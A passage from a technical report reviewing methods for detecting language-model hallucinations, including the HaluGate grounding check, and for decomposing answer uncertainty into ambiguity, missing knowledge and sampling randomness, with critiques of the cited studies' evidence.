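The Explainer, an entailment model like the one that groups answers for semantic entropy, then compares each span with the source. If the source entails the span, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm. A span that the source neither supports nor contradicts gets a severity of 2, and one that the source contradicts, like both Eiffel Tower spans, gets 4.

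Depending on the operator's settings, HaluGate then adds a warning to the response's technical headers for other software to act on, puts the warning in the text, blocks the answer, or only logs the result. vLLM Semantic Router's documentation page, *Hallucination Detection*, suggests using headers for development and monitoring, and blocking answers in high-stakes uses. The check is off by default. If a factual question comes without any tool result or document, HaluGate can only label the answer as unverified.

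Repeated sampling might also catch the wrong height if some answers gave 330 metres and others 500. But every run includes the same tool result, and if the model misreads it the same way each time, the semantic entropy is 0 and sampling misses the error. A grounding check needs only one answer and can flag the contradiction whether or not repeated answers would vary.

### What the developers measured

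The developers report that Sentinel classifies 96.4% of its validation examples correctly. The Detector is much weaker, with an F1 of 59% on its own. It misses nearly half of the unsupported content, and about a third of its flags are false.

These figures match those of LettuceDetect, the open detector whose design HaluGate follows. Kovács and Recski (2025) trained and tested it on RAGTruth, a set of about 18,000 model-written answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The larger of their two models found those passages with a precision of 64.9%, a recall of 54.0% and an F1 of 58.9%.

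The Explainer can remove false flags, but it can't find errors the Detector missed. Because the Detector's recall is 54%, even a perfect Explainer would only bring the F1 to 2 × 1 × 0.54 / 1.54 = 70%. The developers give no accuracy for the complete pipeline, so it is unclear how close HaluGate comes to that maximum. They also tried using a single model to mark the words and name the type of mismatch, but its F1 was only 21.7%.

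HaluGate's stated delay is 76 ms for a typical request and 162 ms for the slowest 1%, on an ordinary processor. The 76 ms consists of 12 ms for Sentinel, 1 ms for extracting the tool result, 45 ms for the Detector and 18 ms for the Explainer. The total is small compared with the 5 to 30 seconds the developers allow for writing an answer. But these figures must be for short sources, since the same announcement lists detection times of about 125 ms for a source of 4,000 tokens and 365 ms for one of 16,000.

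The project's white paper, *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), gives the expected cost per request as

E[cost] = C_S + p(C_D + kC_E),

where C_S, C_D and C_E are the costs of Sentinel, the Detector and one run of the Explainer, p is the share of requests that need checking, and k is the average number of flagged spans. With the typical times, p = 0.5 and k = 1, the cost is 12 + 0.5 × (45 + 18) = 43.5 ms, compared with 63 ms for checking everything. With a 16,000-token source it is about 204 ms instead of 383, so Sentinel is most useful when sources are long. The announcement's own claim is harder to accept. It credits Sentinel with a 72.2% efficiency gain when 35% of requests are non-factual, but skipping 35% of the checks should save about 35% of the checking time, unless the skipped requests happen to have much longer sources.

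### Natural errors, long documents and tool output

Independent tests suggest that detectors of this kind do worse on errors that models make without being told to. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on a benchmark where researchers had instructed a model to hallucinate. On RAGTruth and a new benchmark of their own, both with naturally occurring errors, the F1 was 66 to 69%. Asking a language model to judge the answers worked about as well as using the specialised detectors.

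How well LettuceDetect works also depends on the type of task. When Kovács and Recski tested only whether it could detect that an answer contained unsupported content, its F1 was 88.5% for texts written from structured data, 70.2% for question answering and 59.7% for summaries. Its overall F1 was 79.2%, compared with 58.8% for SelfCheckGPT, but LettuceDetect had trained on other answers from the same dataset, while SelfCheckGPT needs no training.

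Comparing texts can also fail badly. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that combines entailment with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. When it was set to catch about 95% of the unsupported answers in RAGTruth, the detector also flagged 87.7% of the supported ones. A misstated date barely changes what a sentence is about, so a measure of overall similarity can easily miss it.

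Long sources cause another problem, because many small detectors can read only about 8,000 tokens. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, with errors planted in half of the answers. A detector with the 8,000-token limit cut off part of the text in 95% of cases and caught only 6% of the hallucinations. Their new detector, which reads 32,000 tokens, caught 55%. But on RAGTruth's short texts, its F1 for individual tokens was lower than LettuceDetect's (0.53 against 0.62). This test was also run by developers, since the first author leads the vLLM Semantic Router project.

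HaluGate's main use is checking answers against tool results, which RAGTruth doesn't cover. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, built by making small changes to correct answers. A typical error in the tool-output part is one wrong version number, count, filename or status in an otherwise accurate answer. The paper's new detector, a language model with 2 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.72 at marking the wrong words, compared with 0.33 for a general model with 120 billion parameters given the same task. The errors are artificial, so performance on natural ones may well be lower.

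Code was harder still, with the new detector's F1 falling to 0.60 and the older LettuceDetect scoring 0.17. General models often flagged correct new code because it did not appear in the source. Sentinel avoids many such false alarms by skipping programming requests, but that means it doesn't check a coding assistant's reports about test results or installed versions.

### Uncertainty scores once documents are supplied

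*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tests whether a model becomes less sure of an answer when the document in its prompt contradicts that answer, as one might expect. It proposes five axioms, conditions that a sensible uncertainty score should meet when documents are added to a question. The axioms assume that the documents are correct and don't contradict one another.

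Their example question is about the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford. The last column shows average semantic entropy for Llama 2 7B on PopQA, before and after adding a document. The document is relevant in the first four rows.

| Axiom | Answer before → after | Document | Score should | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford → Old Trafford | Supports the answer | Fall | 4.68 → 3.11 |
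| 2 | Wembley → Wembley | Contradicts the answer | Rise | 4.39 → 4.11 |
| 3 | Wembley → Old Trafford | Supports the new answer | Fall | 4.88 → 3.05 |
| 4 | Old Trafford → Wembley | Contradicts the new answer | Rise | 4.83 → 3.69 |
| 5 | No change | Irrelevant | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

(The values can exceed 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples in the counting version, because the paper uses a different formula.)

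The researchers tested seven scores: entropy over strings, semantic entropy, versions of both that give more weight to important tokens (MARS), and three measures of similarity among ten samples. All seven largely violated axioms 2 and 4, falling where they should have risen. The fall for axiom 2 in the table is not statistically significant, but it was when an ordinary search method supplied the documents. With Llama 2, only the two MARS versions met axiom 5, and only in part. With Mistral 7B, every score met it on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

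The scores did satisfy axioms 1 and 3, but this is weak evidence for them because adding almost any document lowered the scores. For Mistral on PopQA, the eigenvalue score described earlier, which roughly counts distinct meanings, fell from 4.18 to 1.08 when the added documents were irrelevant. This is probably because models tend to follow the text in their prompt, so their sampled answers become more alike whether or not the text helps. A threshold chosen on questions without documents would then flag too few answers once documents are added.

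The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the answer key word for word, so some answers marked as contradicted may be right but phrased differently. A second version that used an entailment model to compare answers with documents showed the same failures on axioms 2 and 4. Both models are small and date from before 2025, so the size of the effect could differ in current systems.

Soudani and colleagues improve the scores by adding a grounding check. They multiply the uncertainty score U by a factor that depends on how well the document supports the answer:

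U_new = (k₄ − k₁E − k₂R₁ − k₃R₂) × U.

E measures whether the answers given with and without the document agree. R₁ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and R₂ measures how well it supports the answer given with it. All three run from 0 to 1. The best weights were k₁ = k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20. When the answer stays the same, the score is multiplied by 0.20 if the document fully supports the answer and by 1.15 if the document gives it no support.

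When MiniCheck, a trained fact-checking model, supplied R₁ and R₂, the AUROC of semantic entropy with Llama 2 rose from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. Most of the weight is on R₂, the support for the final answer. But if all ten answers gave the same wrong height for the Eiffel Tower, the counting version of semantic entropy would be zero, and multiplication couldn't raise it. An operator who uses that version should therefore let the grounding check flag an answer by itself.

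Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, uses the effect of the source as the signal. A language model computes the probability of each token in a finished sentence, once with the source in the prompt and once without:

gap = average of [log p(token, with source) − log p(token, without source)].

In an invented example, the token "330" has a probability of 0.90 with the tool result and 0.30 without it, while "500" has 0.02 both times. The gap in log-probability is 1.10 for "330" and 0 for "500", so only "330" draws on the source. A different model from the one that wrote the answer can compute the gap, so the method also works on answers from closed models.

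The gap requires no training and had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745 on RAGTruth, depending on the scoring model. A fact-checking model that read the whole source and a language model acting as judge were both more accurate. The gap worked worst on short factual questions, because a model that has already learned the answer assigns it a high probability even without the source.

### Gaps and errors in the source

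A grounding check can't tell whether a claim is true if the source doesn't cover it. For example, an answer might correctly add that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower when the tool result doesn't mention the builder. HaluGate can mark the claim as unsupported, but it would mark an invented builder the same way, so someone has to look the claim up elsewhere.

Some evaluation tools count only contradictions, so their scores don't show when an answer had no documents to be checked against. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured faithfulness with one such tool, DeepEval. Answers written with retrieved documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict. An audit based on this score would rank the system without sources highest. HaluGate's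 "unverified" label avoids this problem if the auditor counts unverified answers separately from those that passed.

Errors in the source are harder to handle. If the database wrongly lists the tower's height as 350 metres, the check passes an answer that copies the figure and flags the correct answer, 330, as a contradiction. The same happens when a search returns an outdated policy or a document about a different product. The factor proposed by Soudani and colleagues would make this worse, because it lowers the uncertainty score of any answer that agrees with the document.

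## Splitting uncertainty into unclear questions, missing knowledge and random sampling

When a detector flags an answer, the best next step depends on what caused the uncertainty. If the question was unclear, the system can ask the user what they meant. If the model lacks a fact, the system can search for it. If the answers vary only because the software draws words at random, a lower temperature may be enough. A single score such as semantic entropy can be high in all three cases, so several research groups have tried to split uncertainty by cause.

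### The classical formula

The usual formula for separating aleatoric uncertainty (in the question) from epistemic uncertainty (in the model's knowledge) comes from Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*:

H(y | x) = E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x).

Here x is the question, y the answer, and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training data never determine the parameters completely, so many settings remain plausible. The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the average prediction across these settings. The expected entropy, E_θ[H(y | x, θ)], measures how uncertain the prediction is under each setting, on average, and counts as aleatoric. The mutual information, I(y; θ | x), measures how much the predictions differ between settings. It counts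 as epistemic because more data would rule out some of the settings.

In practice, researchers train a few models and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones. The mutual information is then roughly the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, as the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's entropy is 0.325, so the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both models had given "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total would still be 0.693, but all of it would be aleatoric.

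Depeweg and colleagues used the formula to decide which data to collect next, with networks that had two hidden layers of 20 units each. Language models have billions of parameters, so training several full copies to compare them is rarely affordable. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that the mutual information has no tractable estimator at this scale. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) describes a new way to estimate how uncertainty in a network's parameters affects some of its predictions, but adds that nobody has yet shown the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

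Sampling more answers from a single model can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. With only one setting of the parameters, the average prediction and the individual prediction are the same, so the mutual information is zero. All the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even if the model is guessing. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mutual information is zero because one model can't express epistemic uncertainty, not because the model has none.

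### Varying the question instead of the model

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) first tried to approximate an ensemble with a single model. They prompted GPT-3.5 with different sets of worked examples and treated the results as predictions from different models. This didn't distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, since the average aleatoric uncertainty was 0.13 for both.

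They then kept the model fixed and varied the question. A language model writes several clarifications of it. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "This country refers to the US." The model under test answers each clarified question repeatedly, and the total splits as follows, with C for the clarification:

H(y | x) = I(y; C | x) + E_C[H(y | x, C)].

The formula looks almost the same as the classical one, but its two terms swap meanings. The mutual information now measures how much the answers depend on the clarification, so it indicates ambiguity. The expected entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear, and Hou and colleagues attribute most of it to missing knowledge.

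Two questions illustrate the difference. The first, taken from the literature, is about baseball's World Series. The second, which is invented, is about when a little-known footbridge opened. Each question has two clarifications, and the model answers ten times for each clarification.

| Question | Answers to clarification A | Answers to clarification B | Total | Ambiguity | Left after clarification |
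|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has won the most World Series? | "Which team?" Yankees, 10 times | "Which player?" Yogi Berra, 10 times | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| When did the footbridge open? | "To the public?" 1911 five times, 1913 five times | "Officially?" 1911 five times, 1913 five times | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In both cases the 20 answers divide evenly between two meanings, so the total entropy is 0.69 nats. But clarifying the question removes all of that entropy in the baseball case and none of it in the bridge case. The system should ask the first user what they meant and look up the bridge for the second.

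The accuracy of the split depends on the quality of the clarifications. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which applies the same formula to answers grouped by meaning, notes that a generated clarification may not fully resolve the ambiguity. For instance, if a clarification specifies the team but not whether titles won under the club's earlier name count, the answers may still vary, and the formula counts that variation as missing knowledge.

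Hou and colleagues tested whether the ambiguity part of the uncertainty could pick out ambiguous questions. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that an ambiguous question scores higher than a clear one. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. They also used AmbigInst, a set of deliberately vague instructions that they wrote with ChatGPT's help.

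| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Ambiguity part, clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Ambiguity part, the datasets' own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Semantic entropy is close to chance on AmbigQA, and the ambiguity part does much better. The last row suggests that the formula works well and that the main difficulty is writing good clarifications. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA are clear only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, so a model that writes clarifications from memory will miss them.

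The system can also show the clarifications to the user as a list of options. With only a number, the user would learn that something is unclear but not what.

### Spectral uncertainty

Grouping answers requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, give the example of temperatures described as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate". All three differ, but the first two are closer to each other than to the third.

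Their method, spectral uncertainty, uses the same clarifications but replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. It converts each answer into an embedding of its meaning and builds a table that scores the similarity of every pair of answers from 0 to 1. Dividing every entry by the number of answers gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the group probabilities in the entropy formula. The result is called the von Neumann entropy.

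Two answers with similarity s have eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers are identical, s is 1 and the entropy is 0. If they are unrelated, s is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33, whereas the counting version of semantic entropy can only be 0 or 0.69 for two answers.

Walha and colleagues compared it with Hou and colleagues' method on two newer models. For spotting vague instructions, AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.864 with Phi-4 and from 0.697 to 0.860 with Llama 4 Maverick. It rose less on the real questions of AmbigQA, from 0.635 to 0.692 with Phi-4 and from 0.595 to 0.604 with Llama 4. A finer measure of similarity doesn't help much if the clarifications miss the ambiguity.

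The total of the spectral parts scored 0.919 at predicting wrong answers on trivia with Phi-4, compared with 0.847 for semantic entropy. But this comparison favors the methods that use clarifications, because they drew ten answers for each of up to ten clarifications, or up to 100 per question, while semantic entropy used ten.

### Three causes, each measured with five answers

The clarification methods separate uncertainty caused by unclear questions from all other uncertainty. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) aim to score the uncertainty from three sources separately: the question, the model's knowledge and the sampling. For each score, they change one of these, hold the other two fixed, and measure how much the answers vary.

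| Cause, in the paper's terms | What changes | How the model answers | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input ambiguity | Five paraphrases of the question, written by GPT-5 nano | Greedy decoding, one answer per paraphrase | Ask the user to clarify |
| Knowledge gaps | Five copies of the model, each with its own LoRA adapter | Greedy decoding, one answer per copy | Retrieve documents or add training data |
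| Decoding randomness | Five random draws | Sampling, at temperature 0.7 in the main results | Change the sampling settings |

The five adapters are small sets of trainable weights, like those in the entity probes. They learn from the same training questions and differ only in their random seeds. In the classical formula, they stand in for the plausible models. Training them requires white-box access.

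All three scores use the same formula, the version of semantic entropy that includes token probabilities. A program groups the five answers by meaning and computes

U = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the summed probability of the answers in group c, divided by the summed probability of all five. The paper offers an example for the sampling score. Asked who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*, Gemma 3 27B answers "John Astin", correctly, under greedy decoding, but sometimes says "Ted Cassidy" when sampling. Suppose that four answers say Astin, with a probability of 0.6 each, and one says Cassidy, with a probability of 0.2. The groups get 2.4/2.6 = 0.92 and 0.2/2.6 = 0.08, and the score is 0.27. Counting the answers without their probabilities would give 0.50.

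### How well the three scores predict errors

Taparia and colleagues tested the scores on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). These are the AUROC values for detecting wrong answers:

| Questions | Model | Paraphrases | Adapted copies | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
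| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia, paraphrases and random draws are both useful for detecting likely errors. Random draws work better for the smaller model and paraphrases for the larger one. The researchers interpret this as a shift in the cause of errors, with larger models more sensitive to a question's phrasing. They also tested four smaller Gemma 3 models and found the same contrast between the 1-billion-parameter model and the two largest, but no steady trend with size. These results cover only two model families and one set of trivia questions, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

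On arithmetic, three of the six values are at or below chance, and with Gemma, a wrong answer got a lower paraphrase score than a right one about two times in three. Taparia and colleagues conclude that reasoning errors tend to come from confident but mistaken chains of thought, which would fit the consistent errors reported in earlier sections. But the grading may be at fault, because the calibration errors on GSM8K are between 0.81 and 0.93. Gaps that large arise if the grader marks nearly every answer wrong while the scores indicate almost no risk, or the reverse. Either would be strange for a model with 27 billion parameters on school arithmetic.

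Combining the scores gives the clearest result. The researchers sorted the trivia questions into a three-by-three grid, by low, medium or high paraphrase and sampling scores. The model failed on 17% of questions where both scores were low and 83% where both were high, with a steady rise in between. An auditor could use such a grid to decide which answers to check first. The result doesn't yet show that separating the causes of uncertainty helps, because a single score computed from all ten answers might sort the questions just as well.

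The numbers in the grid can't be used as error probabilities without further work. In the cell where both scores were low, the calibration error was 0.635. Only 17% of the answers in that cell were wrong, so the scores must have implied an average failure rate of at least 47% for them, even though they were the answers the model seemed most sure of.

In the paper, random sampling methods also gave a much higher AUROC than greedy decoding or beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable. This is because greedy decoding and beam search involve no random draw, so five runs normally return the same answer and the score is zero.

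### Whether each score measures its cause

A score can predict errors well and still be wrong about their cause. This problem is most obvious with the paraphrase score. GPT-5 nano is told to write questions that preserve the original meaning, and a paraphrase that does this also preserves any ambiguity. For example, "Who holds the record for World Series wins?" is as unclear as the original. If the model takes every version to be about teams, it answers "Yankees" five times and the score is zero, although the user may have meant players. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous question with apparent confidence.

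The paper's illustration shows the opposite mistake. The question "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" gives the composer, the country and the exact date, so there is little for a user to clarify. Yet its "input uncertainty" is 0.72, which is the entropy in bits when four answers agree and one differs. The model's uncertainty is about the fact, and rewording the question is enough to change its answer.

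The five paraphrases therefore measure sensitivity to wording. This is worth knowing, and Kim and colleagues use rephrasing to sort errors by whether any wording corrects them, as a later section explains. But sensitivity to wording is a poor reason to ask the user for clarification. Hou and colleagues' clarifications are better suited to deciding when to ask, because each one deliberately changes the question's meaning by limiting it to one reading.

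The knowledge score fails for a different reason. Its AUROC is 0.499 and 0.498 on trivia, where missing facts should be the main cause of error, probably because the five copies are too similar. Each adapter changes only two kinds of weight matrix in the attention layers, trains for a single pass over the data at a low learning rate, and sees the same questions as the others. The copies also get nearly all their knowledge from one original model. If that model has never learned a fact, or has learned it wrongly, the copies will probably give the same answer under greedy decoding. A score that is zero for nearly every question would have an AUROC close to 0.5. An auditor therefore can't rely on a low score as evidence that the model has learned the answer.

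The sampling score has the opposite problem of picking up too much. It is semantic entropy, which responds to guesses about unknown facts, but here it is labeled decoding randomness and comes with the advice to adjust the sampling. That advice is good for the Gomez question, since the model's most probable answer is right, but harmful for the footbridge question. At a temperature of zero, the model would output 1911 every time, so the warning would disappear even though the answer was still a guess.

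### Why the three scores don't add up

The classical formula and the clarification formula each divide a total into parts, whereas the three scores of Taparia and colleagues are separate measurements that can overlap. Suppose a model gives two answers almost equal probability. Random draws might split three to two, and the greedy answers might split the same way under small changes in wording or in the weights. Each score, computed as the entropy of the answer counts, is then 0.67 nats, and the three add up to 2.02 nats. This exceeds 0.69 nats, the maximum entropy for two answers, because the sum counts the same near-tie three times.

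The researchers acknowledge this, describing the framework as a diagnostic tool and warning that it is not an additive partition, since an ambiguous prompt can also make random draws vary more. The overlap comes from how language models generate text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces uncertainty through four stages: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding. The input and parameters determine the token probabilities, and the decoding procedure then draws from these. Variation seen at decoding may therefore originate in any earlier stage.

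An overlap would matter less if the largest score reliably identified the right remedy, but Taparia and colleagues only cite other work on the three remedies (clarifying questions, retrieval and adaptive decoding) and didn't test any of them. A direct test would apply all three to each group of questions and check whether the matching one raises accuracy most. It would have to measure accuracy rather than uncertainty because Soudani and colleagues found that adding almost any document lowers uncertainty scores, so a fall after retrieval doesn't show that the model has learned the right fact.

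The paper also describes two different rules for deciding which answers are correct. In the main text, an answer counts as correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, is at least 0.3. In the appendix, the answer and the reference must entail each other. If the reference is "John Astin" and the model says "John Wayne", the two share one word of two, so the answer passes the first rule but fails the second. The AUROC figures are hard to compare with those in other papers until it is clear which rule produced them.

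### A three-part split that does add up

Vashurin and colleagues return to a strict division of the total, with separate terms for the question, the model and whatever remains. They vary both the reading of the question, z, and the model, θ:

H(q) = E[H(q_zθ)] + E[KL(q_zθ ‖ q_θ)] + E[KL(q_θ ‖ q)].

Here q_zθ is one model's prediction for one reading, q_θ is that model's average over all readings, and q is the average over all models and readings. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities. The three terms are residual, specification and epistemic uncertainty.

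With two models and two readings, three questions can have the same total of 0.69 nats for different reasons:

| Question | What the two models answer | Residual | Specification | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has won the most World Series? | Both say Yankees for teams and Berra for players | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| When did the footbridge open? | One always says 1911, the other always says 1913 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
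| Will this fair coin land heads or tails? | Both say 50:50 on either reading | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The clarification formula splits uncertainty into only two parts, so Hou and colleagues had to assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. Under that assumption, the 0.69 of uncertainty left after clarifying a question about a coin toss counts as missing knowledge. An operator would then try to improve a model that already predicts the toss as well as possible. Vashurin and colleagues show that Hou's and Walha's formulas are special cases of their own with a single fixed model. They recommend asking a clarifying question when specification uncertainty is high, using a better model when epistemic uncertainty is high, and not answering when only the residual is high.

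The split was tested on 1,000 questions about short passages, with the key information deleted from a copy of each passage, and on 1,971 AmbigQA questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each question. The table gives AUROC values for an ensemble of fine-tuned versions of Gemma E4B, a small open model. The first two columns of figures are for detecting unclear inputs, and the last two are for detecting wrong answers to clear ones.

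| Score | Deleted information | Ambiguous questions | Errors about passages | Errors on AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.771 | 0.668 | 0.660 | 0.554 |
| Residual | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.754 | 0.774 |
| Epistemic | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.615 | 0.680 |
| Total, without clarifications | 0.761 | 0.487 | 0.781 | 0.836 |

The specification term can identify ambiguous questions, while total uncertainty does no better than guessing. The term is barely better than the total at identifying passages with deleted information. The total is best at detecting errors, and computing it requires no clarifications. The other two ensembles in the study show the same pattern, except that in one of them the total does about as well as the specification term on passages with deleted information. Splitting uncertainty is therefore more useful for deciding whether to ask the user something than for deciding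 whether an answer is wrong.

The other two terms are harder to interpret. The residual is supposed to be the uncertainty that no better model could remove. But a clear trivia question has a definite answer, so a model that knew the answer would have no residual uncertainty. Since the residual predicts errors on such questions better than the epistemic term does (0.774 against 0.680), it must include a good deal of missing knowledge. If both models in the table of examples were split 50:50 over the footbridge, their scores would be the same as for the coin. This is because the epistemic term measures only disagreement, and models that are unsure in the same way don't disagree. The knowledge score of Taparia and colleagues has the same weakness.

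Vashurin and colleagues also prove that answer probabilities alone are not enough to tell whether a question was unclear or the outcome is random, because both can produce the same probabilities. Telling them apart requires outside information about what the user might have meant. This information comes from the language model that writes the clarifications, and includes any errors that model makes.

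### The objection that the two labels conflict

Some researchers think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" add to the confusion. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects seven schools of thought on what the terms mean and shows that some of them contradict each other even in very simple cases.

A learner predicting a yes-or-no outcome might, after training, have ruled out all but two models, one in which the answer is always yes and one in which it is always no. Under the classical formula, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the two models disagree completely. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models are still plausible, which makes it close to zero here because only two are left. A third school measures how far the question lies from the training data, which this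 example doesn't specify.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data will not remove the error, so some researchers call it irreducible and therefore aleatoric. Others classify it as epistemic because a curved model would remove it.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in measurements. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study of many estimation methods in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Both kinds of estimate also performed about equally well on the tasks meant for each. An auditor who has both estimates may therefore learn little more than from one alone.

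Their main argument is that, in a conversation, whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the system plans to do next. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. No amount of training would settle the date from those words alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But a chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If it decides to stop asking, the remaining uncertainty becomes irreducible again. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather have systems detect missing information, ask follow-up questions, and describe the remaining possibilities in words.

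They concede that the two terms are still useful for describing roughly what a method is for, and in training, where the classical formula helps to choose new data. They also accept that a number is better than an explanation when the recipient is another program, such as one that withholds answers when the number is above a threshold. Most of the detectors in this report are used this way. They advise anyone who uses the terms to define them and to name the decision the terms are meant to support.

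Taparia and colleagues cite this critique as a reason for their own approach. They drop the two labels and instead name the stage of the process that they vary. This deals with the conflict over definitions, since anyone can repeat the three procedures and get comparable numbers. But "input ambiguity" and "knowledge gaps" are still claims about causes, which the procedures don't establish. The approach also doesn't address conversation, because all three scores describe one question at one moment and can't show whether the user could supply what is missing. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most research still centers on single questions and answers.

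### Reading the cause from the answers

All the methods described so far must generate new answers under changed conditions. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the answers that repeated sampling has already produced. The idea is that answers often include reasons, which may show where the answers differ.

In one example, a model is asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers name Arthur Meighen and mention that he took office in July. Others name Robert Borden and mention that he served until July. The facts are right in both sets of answers, which differ only in the interpretation of "in 1920". In another example, the question is about the energy changes in a flashlight. Half of the answers start from chemical energy. The other half start from electrical energy because they treat the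 battery as a store of electricity, which points to a specific gap in knowledge.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The target model answers each question ten times. Only questions whose answers have an entropy above 0.89 go further.
2. An auxiliary model (OpenAI's o1-mini in most of the experiments) reads the question and all ten answers, and labels the cause as an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. The prompt attributes the answers to a person called Tom, since earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.
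3. If the label includes a knowledge gap, the auxiliary model names the missing fact or concept.

This method works with any model that returns text. It also partly avoids the limit that Vashurin and colleagues proved, because the auxiliary model uses the wording of the answers and its own knowledge of the subject as well as how often each answer occurs. Each flagged question requires ten answers and up to two further calls.

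To check the labels, the researchers clarified every selected question and measured how much the entropy fell. It should fall most where ambiguity caused the uncertainty.

| Questions | Target model | Ambiguous question | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
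| OpenBookQA (school science) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is as expected in every row, and it stayed the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers, but the differences are modest. Clarification also removed a quarter to a half of the uncertainty that the auxiliary model had attributed to missing knowledge. Either many of the labels are wrong, or the clarifications add facts as well as make the question's meaning clear. Nan and colleagues favor the view that clarification helps the model understand the question in general.

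Unlike Taparia and colleagues, they also tried supplying the missing knowledge. For difficult physics and chemistry questions, they searched the web for the missing concept, added a short passage from the results before the question, and had the model answer again. GPT-4o's accuracy on its high-uncertainty questions rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry. Llama 3 8B gained only five or six points. When the researchers examined 40 such questions by hand, the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the passage, usually because of errors in logic or multi-step calculations.

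These gains show that retrieval can help with questions flagged this way. They are weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right, because they are measured against answers given with no passage, and a search based on the question alone might have helped as much. The samples may also be small. For example, GPT-4o's chemistry percentages could come from as few as 27 questions.

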